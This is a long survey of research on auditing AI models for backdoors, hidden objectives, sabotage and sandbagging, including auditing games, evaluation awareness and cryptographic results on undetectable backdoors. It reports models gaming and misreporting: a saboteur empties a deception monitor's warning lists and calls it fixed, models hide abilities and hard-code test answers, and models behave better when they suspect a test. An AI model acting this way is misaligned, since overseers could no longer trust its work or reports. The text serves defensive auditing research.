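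*TokenScanner* (September 2026) checks a LoRA adapter by trying every token in the vocabulary, without generating pictures or needing a prompt that contains the trigger. Like the text scanners, it reports suspicious tokens for someone to verify. It could have difficulty detecting a trigger made of two words that are harmless separately. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (September 2026) learns how denoising normally proceeds and flags departures. Its tests include Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net.

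### Pictures compared with text

A reviewer has to read all twenty cover letters to check them for product placement, but can see twenty pictures at once in a grid. If the pictures came from the most heavily poisoned logo model, about nine would contain the same logo, and many people would probably notice. With the model that had a quarter of its training pictures poisoned, only about two would contain the logo, which would be easier to dismiss.

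The same is true of the two-word biases. In 20 pictures of doctors reading, a clean model would draw about 4 with dark skin and the backdoored model about 16, a difference that is obvious in side-by-side grids. In 20 pictures of Chinese people eating, the expected number of old people is 9 for the clean model and 14 for the backdoored one, a gap that chance could easily produce. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting that bias reliably takes about 60 pictures from each model, and a person or a program has to count the old people in them.

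Once a person has named a feature, software can count how often it appears. LLaVA answered questions such as whether a picture contained a top hat, and *CIDER* uses a logo detector and a database of brand styles. A logo an attacker invented might not be in any such database. Mood is harder to count because it can show in a face, a posture or the weather. Huang and colleagues had LLaVA compare pairs of pictures instead, and it rated the altered picture as more negative in 80.2% of cases. When both pictures were normal, it still rated one as more negative than the other 14.4% of the time, so an AI judge's ratings need to be compared with a baseline from normal pictures.

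## Audits that combine human investigators and software

A tool that separates backdoored models from clean ones in a laboratory may still not help auditors find a hidden behaviour, because they also have to choose what to try, decide which results to believe and finish on time. Researchers test this whole process with a blind auditing game. One team plants a behaviour in a model. Auditors who don't know what it is investigate the model for a limited time and submit an answer, which the first team scores.

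The behaviours in these games include more than backdoors. Some appear only in a particular context, which acts as a trigger, while others affect many kinds of conversation.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams of auditors a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted objective. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI that scores answers to imitate human judges. The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Haiku on fabricated documents that presented these flaws as fact, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Haiku also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective (doing whatever reward models supposedly score highly) rather than 47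 separate habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective.

The organisers planned an open-ended investigation, followed by a clue that the model tended to end its poems with a verse about the poem itself. A correct answer had to attribute this habit to the 52 supposed flaws in reward models and list more than 90% of them. Three teams worked out the cause before they needed the clue. Two of them could use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret.

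| Team | Access | What led to the cause | Hours worked | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Strange outputs, then an SAE feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | Hints in outputs and keyword searches of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Online access to outputs only | Did not find it | 14+ | 70+ |

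All three successful teams found the fabricated documents in a sample of the training data. About one in 10,000 texts was fabricated (roughly 450 of 4.5 million), so the auditors had to use software to narrow the search.

The researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and checked which features became active. One feature responded to text about flaws in reward models, and the training texts that activated it most strongly were the fabricated documents.

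Team 3 used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it. The team began hundreds of answers with a fake private note about what not to mention. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which were good search terms for the training data. Before trying them, the team found a fabricated document by luck while searching for a made-up name that the model often reused.

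Team 1's time probably overstates how much SAEs help, because the organisers had planned only one team with SAEs and made Team 1 a separate team only after a member found the documents in 90 minutes. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) reports that an ordinary search for training texts similar in meaning to the same sentence worked just as well. SAEs did better than this search when the starting point was a strange answer from the model. Searching for texts similar to a chocolate omelette recipe found only recipes, while the features active as the model wrote the recipe included some about flaws in reward models.

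Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Its members noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but without the training data they could not rule out the simpler explanation that somebody had trained each habit directly. Limited access may not fully explain the failure, since Team 3 got its best hints from outputs alone. Unlike the other teams, Team 4 also came from outside Anthropic and had less time after receiving the clue.

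In a real audit, a few documents are unlikely to explain everything wrong with a model. The game also could not measure false alarms, because every team had the same faulty model.

### Repeating the game with an AI investigator

Auditing games with human players are hard to repeat, because players who have learned the answer cannot play again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human players with an investigator agent, an AI system that questions and tests another model. They built 56 models, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of planting the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviours included flattery and a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted them using either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour.

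The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the suspect model in all 13 configurations and had one extra tool in 12 of them. After a fixed amount of work it submitted up to ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. With 16 runs per model and configuration, the benchmark covers about 11,600 audits.

The table shows some of the results. "With helper" means a second AI wrote many varied prompts for the tool, ran them, and gave the agent all the answers.

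| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion (no chat format), with helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling (the model writes the user's message), with helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

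In an earlier summary from March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported a rate of about 37% for the basic agent and above 50% for the best tools. The difference between the versions is small compared with the effect of how the behaviour was planted. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession. It fell to 22.2% for models trained on example conversations with the stronger training, the combination an attacker who knew these results would choose. On those models, no tool improved on the basic agent by more than 2.1 percentage points.

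The benchmark also favors the agent. It doesn't penalize nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right, and every model has something to find, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model.

### A model that flatters only Anthropic researchers

Tools without a helper made almost no difference on average, even though some of them can produce very good evidence. One of the 14 behaviours, a backdoor triggered by a sign that the user works at Anthropic, shows why. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The basic agent rarely found this behaviour because an agent has to mention Anthropic to see it.

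User sampling can reveal the trigger by getting the model to reproduce traces of its training data. The first step of Microsoft's trigger scanner does the same. This model's training conversations involved Anthropic staff, so it writes user messages such as "I am a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems".

But the agent has to use the tool often enough to see such a message. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often tried a useful tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. If one in 20 generated messages mentions Anthropic, the chance of getting at least one mention is 23% after five attempts, 40% after ten, and 99% after 100. A single mention among many other topics is also easy to ignore.

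The helper solved this problem by generating many messages at once. With it, the agent identified the flattery in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The agent still had to devise a test based on the clue, which it did by posing as users from different AI companies and comparing the answers.

With other models, the agent had the evidence and misread it. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers the tests expected. The SAE tool pointed to features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent called it sycophancy.

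Tools can also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as the basic agent. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation.

Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help, which seems likely because Haiku 4.5 is small by current standards. The benchmark had no human auditors, so it does not show whether people would make the same mistakes with the same tools.

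### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had learned about Anthropic's internal work. To produce training examples, they instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic's projects, recorded what it did and removed the instructions from the record. Two saboteurs learned from a model told to be subtle and one from a model told to do as much damage as possible.

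The saboteurs caused damage, for example by deleting data and breaking code, mainly when they worked on Anthropic's own projects. That context acted as a trigger, although some sabotage spread to other coding tasks. The researchers did not train the saboteurs to evade an audit, so they call them overt. The other two models in the game were benign. One was the starting model, and the other was a copy of it trained on documents based on the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude.

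In the first part of the audit, Petri turned about 700 starting instructions into about 2,100 test conversations, summarised and scored each one, and produced average scores and an overall report for each model. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results and classify the five models. He got all five right. He wrote of the saboteurs that there was a ">97% chance that they're trying to sabotage us", and he put the chance below 50% for each benign model.

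The overall reports and average scores clearly exposed only the saboteur trained to do maximum damage. The other two scored no worse on average than the benign models, and their overall reports did not identify them as saboteurs, even though in its notes on individual conversations, Petri had almost always flagged the incriminating ones.

Averaging hid the evidence because the incriminating conversations were rare. Suppose Petri scores 2,000 conversations with a benign model from 1 to 10, and the average is 2.00. A saboteur gets the same scores except in ten conversations, where it gets 10 instead of 2, raising its average to 2.04. If individual scores typically vary by about 2 points, chance alone moves an average of 2,000 scores by about 0.04, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But sorting the conversations by score would put those ten at or near the top.

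Bowman did much the same, reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. A score for bizarre behaviour was especially useful. In one conversation, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitors other AI models for signs of deception. It emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported that the program was fixed. In another, a saboteur refused an unauthorised request but mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic in its private reasoning.

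A high score was not enough to identify a saboteur, because the benign models were unusually erratic and also had bad conversations. One benign model gave a clearly false report while assigned to monitor another system. Bowman looked for further examples of sabotage by that model but could not confirm any. If the benign models had behaved as well as the released version of Sonnet 4.5, the average scores alone would have identified all three saboteurs.

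Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the human auditor was necessary. The experiment supports the narrower claim that someone or something had to read the individual conversations instead of relying on the totals. It did not test whether a second AI agent, told to read the highest-scoring conversations, would have done as well as the human.

The result also comes from only one auditor and five models. Flipping a coin for each model would classify all five correctly one time in 32, though Bowman's explicit examples of sabotage suggest that his result was probably not luck. He did miss some evidence. When the researchers later prompted one saboteur model with the words "The next time I'm deployed", without the usual chat format, it continued with a plan to insert "vulnerabilities and backdoors".

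The greatest limit is that the sabotage was overt. If a model made its work only slightly worse, no single conversation would prove sabotage. An auditor would have to compare the model's average performance with what the model is capable of, and Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their auditing agents do this well.

### False alarms in the sandbagging game

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a game about this harder problem. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. The planting team trained two models to imitate a weaker model unless the input contained a password. These models are like backdoored models in reverse, since the planted behaviour appears by default and the password switches it off. The game also included three benign models, two of which the planting team had given odd habits to mislead the auditors.

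Three or four auditors spent 160 person-hours on the five models. They read transcripts, tried prompts that might bring out better performance, and used probes to detect deception. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also fine-tune the models. The table shows how likely they thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After 160 hours | After 80 more hours, with fine-tuning |
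|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first stage and two by the end, while calling every model benign would have given three correct answers. They probably exaggerated their confidence, but their written conclusion was just as wrong, since it named Cedar, a sandbagging model, as "the only model that should be deployed".

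Each false alarm had an understandable cause. Baobab used too many double negatives, which set off the deception probes. Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic as it reasoned, which made its reasoning hard to follow. Yew was a small model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger, so its ordinary results could look like those of a large model underperforming on purpose. The choice of tests added to the problem, because the small trusted model that the auditors used for comparison won or drew 97% of its games of noughts and crosses, and a benign model that played less well appeared to be hiding something.

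Cedar escaped detection because it made the mistakes a weaker model would make. When asked how many musical instruments were in a list, it gave the correct answer, 11, if the prompt contained the password. Without the password it answered 8, which looked like an ordinary counting error. The probes pointed to Cedar, but the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them.

Fine-tuning helped because it tested what a model could do. Training Cedar on a single correctly answered test question was enough to restore its performance on that test. Later analysis found that the same method would probably have exposed Oak's underperformance on the hacking puzzles, but the auditors ran out of time to try it. The method is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, because training on one example sometimes improved benign models too.

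The planting team designed its decoys to cause false alarms, so these results don't show how often false alarms would occur in an ordinary audit. Taylor and Bloom, in a commentary on the game, also point out that the sandbagging auditors had a different task from those in the 2025 game at Anthropic, who had to find an explanation for one model's behaviour. The sandbagging auditors already had the explanation and had to decide which models it fitted, which makes unjustified suspicion harmful.

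Reading transcripts exposed the saboteurs because some conversations contained acts that could not have been mistakes. It did not expose the sandbaggers, whose wrong answers could all have been accidental. Backdoors that insert ordinary security flaws would probably also be hard to detect this way, because such flaws can occur by accident too.

### Models that suspect a test

An audit can also fail because the model behaves differently when it recognises an audit. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien explains that the model can mislead testers by hiding an ability or by appearing safer than it is. If someone trained a model to misbehave only outside tests, any sign of real use would be the trigger, and testers could expose the misbehaviour only with prompts that convincingly imitated real use.

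In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models have become harder to oversee in several ways (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In 96% of runs of one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

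The 96% measures how often the subject came up, not how often it changed what the model did. To get closer to measuring that effect, Anthropic has an AI investigator with interpretability tools review each audit conversation, and a judge scores whether awareness of a test shaped one of the model's choices. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of conversations with Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

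In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task on which they tended to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the results very tentative because the work took only a couple of days and the main comparison used one task.

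Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested made covert harmful behaviour more common, and that adding it had the opposite effect. An audit of a suspicious model may therefore underestimate how badly it would behave in use. Test awareness also makes improvements between models hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in repeats of a security test, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test was responsible.

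A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. In AISI's original test, in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no connection to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise auditors to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

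Auditors cannot rely on a model's written reasoning to find out whether it suspects a test. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a Mythos model acting on such a suspicion with no trace of it in the written reasoning. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI models, argues that outside auditors therefore need white-box access, for example to steer a model's activations during a test. Team 4 in the 2025 game had access only to the model's outputs, the kind of access Apollo considers inadequate.

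In the saboteur audit, one model's private reasoning included whether the situation was real or a test. It also included the idea that refusing the unauthorised request could earn the model trust and more freedom for later sabotage, and the model refused. The refusal alone would have counted in the model's favour. Bowman could recognise it as a saboteur from conversations like this only because the reasoning was visible and the model had not learned to keep its goal out of that reasoning.

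### Which work fell to software and which to people

Software did the high-volume work of running and scoring test conversations, searching millions of training texts, and generating prompts that an investigator would not have thought of. People decided where to look and what a finding meant. In the 2025 game, they chose the sentence that activated the revealing feature and the wording of the fake private note. In the saboteur audit, Bowman decided which strange conversations amounted to sabotage.

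This division partly reflects how the researchers set up the experiments. Only the saboteur audit reports both what software concluded alone and what a person concluded using it on the same models, and it had one auditor. AuditBench suggests that AI investigators struggle to form the right hypothesis, but it tested a small model. The sandbagging game shows that people struggle with this too. After 160 hours of work, they settled on the wrong explanation for four of five models, and they distrusted the probes that pointed to Cedar.

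People cannot review very large collections of records without software. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during tests. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. A person reading one transcript a minute without a break would need more than 17 years for the 9.2 million alone.

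An earlier search by AI agents had covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set that should have been included. Anthropic noticed the omission only while gathering files for METR, an outside evaluator. One of the missing transcripts contained the fourth incident.

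## Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

The auditors in these games failed when they ran out of time, chose the wrong tests or misread the results. Even without these problems, they could not have detected some kinds of backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical test can detect. In some cases this holds even if the inspector has every weight and all the training data.

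In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on all the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can work out a tiny change to any application that guarantees approval, such as different final digits in the amount requested. This change is the trigger. The model in this example is a classifier, not a generative model.

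### What undetectable means

The definition compares an honest training procedure with a dishonest one that plants a backdoor. An inspector receives a model from one of them and has to say which. The inspector's advantage is:

advantage = |P(flag a backdoored model) − P(flag a clean model)|

A test's advantage is the gap between its detection rate and its false positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a coin flip. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage, so that every efficient test's AUROC is almost exactly 0.5.

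"Efficient" and "negligible" have exact meanings that depend on a security parameter n, which works much like the length of an encryption key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵. An advantage is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/n^c for every constant c. For example, 1/2ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not. Trying every possible key is not efficient, and for a 128-bit key it would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion guesses per second.

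A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test with black-box access can detect it, and white-box undetectable if this is also true of tests with white-box access. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) calls the white-box guarantee strictly stronger, because a white-box inspector can also run every black-box test.

### What the theorems cover

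The black-box theorem applies to every classifier and every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. An inspector who can see the weights may notice the added machinery, which the attacker does not try to hide, but cannot efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor. Trigger inversion would therefore fail, even though other white-box methods might flag the model.

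The white-box theorem covers much less. It applies to random Fourier features, a training method from 2007 that produces a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign[Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))]

The trainer chooses the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random, leaves them fixed, and learns only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer can follow this procedure exactly, on the right data, except for tampering with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers. One such problem is telling whether the shortest distance between grid points is below a given length or far above it.

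Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron. Their proof instead assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a hidden group of points in a random graph that are all connected to each other.

### Why a detector would break cryptography

Both proofs show that anyone with a working detector could use it to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

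In the black-box case, the problem is forging a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can produce. The clean and backdoored models give the same output for every input without a valid signature. A test could therefore tell them apart by their outputs only if it submitted an input with a valid signature, which would require forging one.

In the white-box case, the problem is to tell ordinary random numbers from numbers with a hidden pattern. Someone with an efficient detector could do it in four steps:

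1. Take a batch of numbers of unknown origin.
2. Use them as the random numbers in the honest training procedure.
3. Run the detector on the resulting network.
4. If the detector reports a backdoor, conclude that the numbers contain the pattern.

Any efficient detector of the pattern could also be used to solve the lattice problems efficiently. This is true however the detector works, so the result applies to probes, AI investigators and methods not yet invented, as well as the spectral signatures of Tran and colleagues. A fast algorithm for the lattice problems would remove the guarantee, but it would not necessarily give defenders a detector.

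### Deeper networks and language models

Neither white-box result applies directly to a modern language model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that both require a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution, and nobody can write down such a distribution for a pre-trained model.

The lattice-based backdoor also gives its owner less power than it seems to. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better.

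In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to language models. Their result relies on obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can work out how it works. They assume that honest developers also obfuscate their models, for example to protect trade secrets, because otherwise an obfuscated model would stand out. For language models, they also assume a method of hiding a secret message in an ordinary-looking prompt. The kind of obfuscation they need exists in theory but is far too inefficient to use in practice.

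Bogdanov and colleagues build a backdoor without obfuscation for networks with many layers. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The backdoor lets the trainer change any input substantially while leaving the output almost the same.

Even an inspector with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This is because honest networks also contain pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs, and a backdoored network differs mainly in that its trainer knows how to find them. In a test of a single layer with n = 100 and m = 10, the trainer's pairs had outputs about 10⁻¹⁰ apart, while the best of three algorithms without the key reached only 0.03.

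However, the guarantee is weak for small networks. The researchers' trial network for pictures of clothing compressed 784 numbers into 256, so √(m/n) is about 0.57. They leave the exact figure for networks of practical size to future work.

| Result | Models covered | Inspector's access | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Any classifier | Black-box | One-way functions exist |
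| Same paper | Random Fourier features, one hidden layer | White-box | Lattice problems are hard |
| Same paper | Random ReLU networks, one hidden layer | White-box | Finding a planted clique is hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated classifiers and language models | White-box | One-way functions and strong obfuscation exist; for language models, also a way to hide messages in prompts |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Some deep networks with a fixed random first layer | White-box, unlimited computing | None |

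### More reviewers and better software

Where a white-box theorem applies, it limits human and automated inspectors equally. A thousand reviewers can do a thousand times the work of one, but an attacker can cancel that out by making the key slightly longer. Ten extra bits are enough against a search through all possible keys. Human judgement would help only if people could solve the underlying mathematical problem without a long computation.

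But the theorems only limit what inspectors can learn from the model and its training data. They don't rule out other evidence, such as provenance records, a leaked key or a triggered input that somebody catches in use. With the random Fourier backdoor, one triggered input and its original are enough to reveal the key.

The theorems also show that such backdoors are possible, but not that attackers use them. Scanners and probes in earlier experiments evidently caught a different kind of backdoor. We can't infer from those results how common undetectable backdoors are, since nobody could count them by inspecting models.

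An attacker who can only poison training data has fewer options. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who teach a model its trigger only through the labels on poisoned examples, by choosing which inputs to pair with the payload. If the rule for recognising triggers is too hard to learn from examples, the backdoor won't work. If the model can learn the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and get a working copy of it. For a backdoor with an attack success rate of 0.97 and a false trigger rate of 0.01, the copy would be wrong on at most 3% of similar inputs.

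Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's accuracy rose together when the rule depended on a secret that was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when the secret was hard to learn. The result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor. Reconstruction requires examples of triggered inputs, which someone inspecting an unfamiliar model usually doesn't have.

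### Neutralising a backdoor without detecting it

A defender can remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

Their method builds on an old technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but an attacker has made it give the wrong answer to 17 + 25. To get the right answer, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 17 + 60, which gives 77. The user then asks for 25 − 60, which gives 65 because the results wrap around at 100. Last, the user asks for 77 + 65 and gets 42, the correct sum. Because the user picks the number at random, the program almost never receives the question that the attacker corrupted.

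If the program is wrong on a random 15% of questions, all three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods, with only black-box access to the model, work for some machine-learning tasks. When the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, the defender can clean the model's answer to one input at a time. For another class of tasks, including those a shallow decision tree can solve, the defender can produce an entire clean model. The cleaned answers are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor.

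These guarantees require no trust in the model, but they depend on the task having a simple mathematical structure. Writing code or summarising a report has no known structure of this kind, so the method doesn't yet offer a way to clean a language model. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work in practice.

Other ways of neutralising a backdoor are less secure. The 2022 paper proposes adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, which can cancel a small trigger. However, an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it. Further training may not help. The attacker can rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged, although a defender would probably notice that the training had no effect.

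### Detecting the trigger when someone uses it

Inspecting a model before release is harder than checking one particular input while the model is running. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the second task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function, f, and the distribution of its inputs.
2. Chance selects one input, x*, as the trigger.
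3. The attacker builds a backdoored function that gives a different answer from f on x* but disagrees with f on at most a tiny share of inputs, ε.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with x*, and has to say which.

The defender has white-box access. The positive results require the trigger to be chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it could make detection impossible. Real attackers choose their triggers, so these results don't directly apply to them.

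The defender can succeed in this game whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples. The defender trains new copies on the suspect function's outputs for random inputs, then checks whether most copies agree with the suspect function on the suspicious input. Because the backdoor affects so few inputs, the copies are unlikely to learn it. Haselhorst and colleagues relied on a similar effect when they trained a clean model to imitate a suspect one on harmless prompts.

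For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defender doesn't need to train anything. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually has to sit at the end of a long branch, so the defender can flag any input that follows an unusually long branch. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million reaches an endpoint 30 or more questions deep. As with anomaly detection in activations, this works because the triggered answer has an unusual cause.

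If one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for every program of reasonable size. Neural networks can imitate such programs, so no efficient defence can protect all networks either. But Christiano and colleagues note that a defender with the secret key used to build their hard example could easily spot the trigger, so knowing how a model was made can make an otherwise infeasible detection problem easy.

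### Control over training

A customer with some control over training can prevent certain backdoors instead of looking for them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest requiring the trainer to supply a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because a trainer can carry out the white-box attacks by tampering with these numbers alone. The customer could supply the numbers, or several parties could generate them together so that no single party controls them.

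Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The proof also works only if the customer can specify the whole procedure in advance, as when a company merely rents out its computers. A customer who relies on the company to design the training has no agreed procedure to check the work against.

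## What human review can contribute to assurance

Few customers can get a mathematical proof of how a company trained its model, so most have to rely on assurance, the evidence and argument that justify using a model despite some remaining doubt. Developers and regulators often count "human review" as part of that evidence, but the phrase covers four jobs.

### Four jobs called human review

| Job | Evidence it can supply | Main weakness |
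|---|---|---|
| Reading samples of outputs or training data | Examples of a payload or of poisoned text; if there are none, an upper limit on how common recognisable ones are | Misses rare triggers and payloads that look innocent |
| Investigating alerts from scanners, monitors or users | A working trigger, or an innocent explanation for the alert | Cannot start until something raises an alert |
| Deciding on release | A record of the tests considered and the reasons for the decision | Can be no better than the evidence behind it |
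| Answering for the decision | A named person with a reason to demand good evidence | Adds no direct evidence about the model |

Reviewers can learn about a model by reading samples and investigating alerts. Signing a release form tells an executive nothing new about the weights, though someone who expects to be blamed for a bad release may insist on another test. In the saboteur audit, software had already scored the conversations, so Bowman was reading samples and following up alerts at the same time.

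Anyone can check a trigger that an investigator has found, but a report of finding nothing is only as reliable as the investigator's skill, time and access allow.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) similarly separates the roles of people who work with automated decision systems. These roles include correcting errors and bias, adding resilience, justifying decisions, protecting dignity and providing accountability. One person can succeed in one role and fail in another. For example, a hospital could make a doctor accountable for an AI diagnosis without giving the doctor time to check it.

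### What a clean scan justifies

Suppose that 1% of the models in a repository have a backdoor in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed sentence. The 1% is an assumption, since nobody knows the real figure. In the tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft's scanner caught 36 of 41 such models, a detection rate of 87.8%. If p is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the chance that a model has a backdoor after a clean scan is:

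p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If the scan has no false positives, a clean result lowers the chance that a model has this kind of backdoor from 1% to 0.01 × 0.122 / (0.01 × 0.122 + 0.99), or about 0.12% (one in 800). The result depends heavily on the assumed starting rate. If 10% of the models had such a backdoor, the chance after a clean scan would be 1.3%.

The detection rate is also uncertain because it was measured on only 41 models. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%, in which case a model with a clean scan would still have a 0.25% chance of containing a backdoor. Even 75% may be too optimistic, because all 41 models had the same trigger and payload.

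These figures apply only to backdoors like the ones in the tests. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 outputs from their model with the Harry Potter backdoor, using the scanner's approach of letting the model write freely. Only one output was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have activated the backdoor. If the scanner caught only 10% of backdoors of this kind, a clean scan would lower a 1% chance that a model has one to 0.9%.

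A real repository might contain several kinds of backdoor. Suppose that half of the backdoored models resemble those in Microsoft's tests and the scanner never catches the other half. A clean scan then lowers the chance that a model is backdoored from 1% to 0.56%, and repeat scans could not bring it below about 0.5%.

### What a flag justifies

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. The table shows what this range would mean for 10,000 models, 100 of which have a backdoor like those in the tests.

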